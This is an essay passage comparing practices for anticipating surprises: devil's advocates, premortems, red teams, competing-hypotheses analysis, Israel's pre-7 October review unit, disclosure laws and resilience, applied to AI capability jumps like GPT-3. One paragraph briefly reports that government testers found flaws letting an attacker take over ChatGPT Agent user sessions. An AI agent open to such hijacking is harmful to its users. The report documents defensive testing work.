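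How well devil's advocates do in experiments depends on what researchers compare them with. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from more than 20 years of research that groups with a devil's advocate do better than groups that simply rely on an expert. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, and found that the real dissenters were better at getting a group to think of new solutions. An assigned critic mostly made people think of more arguments for the view they already held. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending, and that a real dissenter helps even when wrong, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous.

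### Premortems and red teams

In a premortem, the members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Managers often hear that this makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. According to *The premortem*, a book chapter on the technique, the 1989 study behind that figure did not assess whether the reasons were good. The chapter also describes an experiment in which 178 students judged a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. That is an improvement only if they were overconfident before the exercise.

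In *Improving Planning*, teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military review for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people reviewed an engineering plan either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. They identified similar numbers of problems and solutions with either method, so perhaps any exercise that makes people think about failure would work as well.

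In 2019 a ministry could have run a premortem by imagining that it was 2023 and that its assumption of one AI system per task had failed. Somebody might have suggested that text predictors had simply got bigger, since the GPT-2 paper was public. But the premortem trials dealt with fouls in a field exercise, which are familiar mistakes, so they don't show that a premortem can help people identify a cause that nobody in the room takes seriously.

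A red team plays the opponent. Langan Riekhof and Lin want scientists and engineers to do this by working under a competitor's constraints and trying to build what it might build. For example, before DeepSeek's release, a team restricted to the chips that Chinese companies could buy might have found the software techniques that DeepSeek used. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that these exercises fail when the players know too little about the rival and assume it would act as they would, which is another case of mirror imaging.

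Israel's experience shows that red teams are valuable and that their tests should be repeated when defenses change. In a 2016 simulation that Janice Stein describes in *Bringing Politics Back In*, a few dozen attackers playing Hamas fighters got through an earlier version of the Gaza border fence. Israel then built a much better fence for more than a billion dollars, and had so much confidence in it that nobody seems to have tested it the same way. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, add that analysts could have played out the Hamas attack plan that Israel obtained in 2022 to see whether it was really beyond the group's ability.

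### Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. The best known is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Only inconsistencies count towards the score, and the explanation with the fewest ranks as most likely.

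That rule can give odd results. Suppose four of five pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and the fifth strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. On the usual scale, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomized trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months in the job. Half used the method after a half-day of training, and the other half worked however they liked. All of them had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5 to 45 percent, and had 12 clues about the man, such as his age and language. If the clues are treated as independent, the correct probability is 46 percent for the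 most likely tribe and 31 percent for the second. The last three rows of the table come from a second analysis of the same trial.

| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
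| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in error and in the totals could be due to chance. The method helped analysts recognize which clues were informative, but their probability estimates did not improve. The clearest harm was that they ignored the population shares, perhaps because the method doesn't tell them how to use a starting probability. Anyone judging scaling in 2019 would have had the same trouble, since so much depended on how likely they already thought generality was. Dhami and colleagues also found that only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting misfits alone, so the trial tests the method as newly trained people use it.

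In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested the method on a task closer to real police work. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, using informants of varying reliability. People who used the method did no better on any of several checks of whether their probabilities were consistent. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people using the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. That mistake would have been serious in 2019, when most of the papers on scaling reported versions of one finding.

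One result favours the method, or at least structured techniques in general. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study which found that intelligence reports using such techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports. Covering more outcomes does not necessarily make a report more accurate, and the analysts who used the techniques may already have been more open-minded. But breadth could matter most for a surprise like GPT-3. Participants in both experiments were given a complete list of possible answers, whereas many researchers in 2019 would not have listed a general text predictor.

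It might therefore be worth keeping the list and dropping the scoring. In the tribe trial, adjusting the analysts' answers afterward improved accuracy more than the training had. Making each analyst's four numbers add up to 100 percent removed 35 percent of the error, and averaging all 50 analysts as well brought the reduction to 61 percent. Some of that reduction is mechanical, since averaging random guesses also shrinks their error.

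### Israel's review unit before 7 October

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. By 2023, according to Hanauer and Connell, the unit consisted of one civilian and a small number of reservists. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October, the unit's head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. He sent notes to senior military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case in a speech on the 26th and before the head of military intelligence the next day.

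He sent the second note at an unlucky time, the day after a false alarm. Some officers had expected a limited attack around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September, and the army had sent extra infantry to the Gaza border. Nothing happened, and Stein writes that commanders became more confident that Hamas was deterred.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when everyone knew the outcome. The notes are dated and went to many recipients, so an inquiry could check their contents. He also seems to have predicted something smaller than what happened. An Israeli headline that Hanauer and Connell cite quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A government that believed him completely might have prepared only for a raid.

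Hanauer and Connell call the unit's staffing inadequate but doubt that more people would have persuaded the generals. When a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was rehearsing its attack plan, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." No senior commander is known to have requested a review that questioned the prevailing view until about three hours before the attack began.

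An earlier reform had lapsed even faster. Barnea writes that the commission of inquiry into the 1973 war recommended an independent intelligence adviser for the prime minister. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the job. He resigned after a year, complaining that he had neither resources nor cooperation, and no prime minister has replaced him.

Stein thinks such reforms fail because they do not change leaders' priorities. In March and July 2023, the head of military intelligence's research division wrote to Prime Minister Netanyahu that the fight over his plan to weaken the courts was making Israel look vulnerable. The head of the domestic security service told him that war was coming. Netanyahu treated the warnings as political interference and made it known that any future warning of war should include detailed information. His coalition cared most about settlements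 in the West Bank, where the army had 21 or 22 battalions on the morning of the attack, compared with about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border. Stein concludes that there are "no technical or organizational fixes" for the political causes of surprise.

The distribution of troops is good evidence for this, but two facts in Stein's own account count against making politics the main cause. Intelligence officers dismissed the Hamas attack plan in 2022, months before that coalition took office in December, and never showed it to the prime minister. And in 1973 the political leaders, Golda Meir and Moshe Dayan, repeatedly challenged the estimate that war was unlikely. The head of military intelligence assured them that a special listening system had picked up nothing, without mentioning that he had switched it off. A dissenter may need a willing leader to succeed, but in 1973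 having willing leaders wasn't enough.

Langan Riekhof and Lin propose the only reform aimed at leaders, which is that inquiries should examine why officials made no contingency plans and what harm resulted. Their reason is that those officials can blame the analysts if an inquiry covers only failures of warning. It is unknown whether this would change anyone's behavior. A year after the October 7 attack, Netanyahu had not allowed an official commission of inquiry.

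### A funded minority in a research field

Machine learning has no single decision-maker, like a prime minister, whom dissenters must persuade. Its nearest equivalent to a successful review unit before 2020 was OpenAI, which believed something most of the field doubted and had the money to test it. Unlike the Israeli officer, who could only write another note, OpenAI didn't have to win the argument first.

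A public funder could copy that arrangement on purpose. It would first survey researchers to find out which important beliefs only a minority hold, since language researchers in 2022 badly misjudged how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. It would then hire people who already held such a belief, following Nemeth's finding about real dissent, and give them a budget for experiments. Before each experiment, they and a group of mainstream researchers would write down their predictions. In 2019 the obvious project was to test whether larger versions of GPT-2 learned more from examples in the prompt.

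Such a team would cost $3.4 million a year, with eight researchers at $300,000 each and $1 million for computing time. That is less than GPT-3 probably cost to train. Whoever funds the team should also have to respond to its findings in writing and say what result would change that response. Otherwise the team's notes will go unanswered, as similar notes did in Israel.

The minority view will change over time, so a team founded today might need to include people who think progress is about to stall. Most dissenters are wrong, so many of the experiments would find nothing, and a funder might lose patience after three dull years. A fair test would be whether the team's recorded predictions beat the mainstream group's over perhaps five years. If they didn't, the money would do more good elsewhere.

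### What companies have to tell governments

OpenAI published most of what it knew about GPT-3, so a disclosure law would have added little in 2020. Companies now reveal less about how they build their models, and new abilities often first appear in their private tests.

The newest arrangement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and several AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls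 are due by 31 January 2027.

Neither date had passed by early December, so nobody knows yet how well the audits will work. The sequence is awkward because companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its procedures is also unlikely to discover an ability that the procedures don't cover.

Some duties are already law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The company must also assess the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within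 15 days, and the largest must also send it regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Of the duties in the two laws, these summaries are the closest to a warning before release. The California law may not last in this form, because a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

GPT-3 would not have triggered any of these reports. Its training used about a thirtieth of the European computation threshold and a three-hundredth of the Californian one. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but any fixed threshold becomes less useful as better methods produce more capable models with the same computation. The laws also mainly cover danger, so a sudden gain in harmless abilities would not count as a safety incident.

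A duty to report surprises would fit the GPT-3 case better. Before training a large model, a company would record what it expected the model to be able to do, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's coding scores. If the results fell well outside its predictions, it would have to tell the government within days. Companies could evade the rule by predicting very wide ranges, so an outsider would have to score the predictions for precision as well as accuracy.

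### Outside testers and staff who warn

Outside testing has found at least some problems. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how American government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two flaws that together could let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The testers had early access to learn how the system worked, but they found the flaws after its release. The account is also OpenAI's own, and it reflects well on the company. Security flaws are easier to find than new general abilities, since testers know what a break-in looks like.

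The main weakness is that the company usually decides who gets access, for how long, and what they may publish. A government could require companies to give access for a fixed period before release, but this would delay every model, including those that turn out to be ordinary.

Employees can see things that outside testers don't. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped such agreements after the press reported on them. California's law now bars large AI developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires the developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law would probably not protect an engineer who merely thought a model was far more general than the public realized.

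Protecting dissenters addresses fear, which was a real problem in Israel, where a senior officer admitted afterwards that people had been afraid to speak to their superiors. It doesn't help when people speak up and aren't believed, as happened to the soldiers watching the Gaza border. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI was suppressing a warning about GPT-3 in 2020, so this practice is better suited to today's secretive companies than to the original surprise.

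### Preparing without a warning

Wohlstetter ended her book on Pearl Harbor by arguing that the United States could not count on being warned and should design its defenses to work anyway. "Our plans must work without it," she wrote, referring to certainty about an enemy's intentions. One of the soldiers whose warnings Israel ignored reached the same conclusion. In an e-mail shortly before the attack, the soldier predicted that there would probably not be enough warning to prevent it and said it was time to work out how to limit the damage. Stein attributes the e-mail to a border lookout, while Hanauer and Connell attribute it to the sergeant in signals intelligence.

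Israel had built its army on the opposite principle. Barnea explains that David Ben-Gurion, its first prime minister, wanted a small standing force and a large reserve that would mobilize when intelligence warned of war, so the country could spend its money on development. Azar Gat thinks warnings are too unreliable for this and wants a larger standing army. Barnea objects to the cost and argues that officers could have done better by considering how much damage an attack would do, as well as how likely it was. On that reasoning, even a small chance of invasion justified moving troops at dawn on 7 October.

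Governments can prepare for a surprising model for less than an army costs, with measures that are useful whichever ability arrives next. Britain announced its AI taskforce about five months after ChatGPT's release, and a few permanent staff who could test new models would have saved most of that time. Schools could set some exams that don't depend on unsupervised writing, and legislators can avoid rules that assume each system has one purpose.

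Langan Riekhof and Lin would also have officials write and rehearse response plans in advance. Their best example is the quantum computer that may one day break today's encryption, because agencies can already work out which old secrets it would expose. They want governments to decide beforehand who will speak to the public in a crisis. For a model like ChatGPT, a plan might name the people who test it in the first week and the departments that need the results.

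People tend to write plans for the previous surprise. Hanauer and Connell report that Israel concentrated on tunnels after Hamas used them in 2014, and on rockets after the bombardment of 2021. In 2023 the attackers came over and through the border fence. A government that planned carefully for another ChatGPT might be just as unprepared for a model that causes harm without the public ever using it.

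Resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, depends less on predicting the next event. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on the technology. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt even when a new ability surprises them.

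Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked program curl, which is a small example in favour of resilience. But other organizations needed the head start Anthropic gave them to repair their software, so they still relied on a warning. ChatGPT also reached the public faster than schools or ministries could adjust. The case for resilience is weakest for harms that are too fast or too large to recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. A single disaster of that kind would refute the idea that slow adoption leaves enough time.

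The table compares these practices with the forecasts and tests that would give them something to act on. The costs are rough judgments.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Evidence of effect | Cost | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast panels and capability tests | Vague expectations and missing measurements | Some good forecasts a year ahead; weak on new kinds of ability | Moderate | Nobody asks about the ability that matters |
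| Assigned devil's advocate | Shared assumptions | Better than no critic in the laboratory; ignored in Israel in 2023 | Low | Becomes a ritual |
| Funded dissenting team | Shared assumptions and experiments nobody runs | Indirect, from studies of real dissent and OpenAI's example | A few million dollars a year | The funder picks cranks or loses patience |
| Red team | Mirror imaging and untested defenses | Single cases, such as the 2016 fence exercise | Moderate | Players act like themselves, or nobody repeats the exercise |
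| Premortem | Overconfidence in a plan | Fewer errors by cadets; no clear advantage over imagining the worst case | An afternoon | Produces only familiar causes |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Settling on an answer too early | No gain in accuracy in a trial with 50 analysts | Training and time | Ignores starting probabilities and counts evidence twice |
| Reports to governments and audits | Evidence that stays inside companies | None yet for the 2026 audits | Moderate | Thresholds miss the important model |
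| Outside testing before release | Companies judging their own models | Has found security flaws; little evidence on general abilities | Moderate, plus delay | The company limits access or publication |
| Protection for staff who warn | Fear of punishment | Little direct evidence | Low | Managers hear the warning and don't believe it |
| Response plans | Slow or confused reaction | Mostly examples | Low to moderate | Officials plan for the previous surprise |
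| Resilience | Surprises that no one predicts | Single cases, such as curl | Low to very high | No one is responsible for it, or the harm comes too fast |
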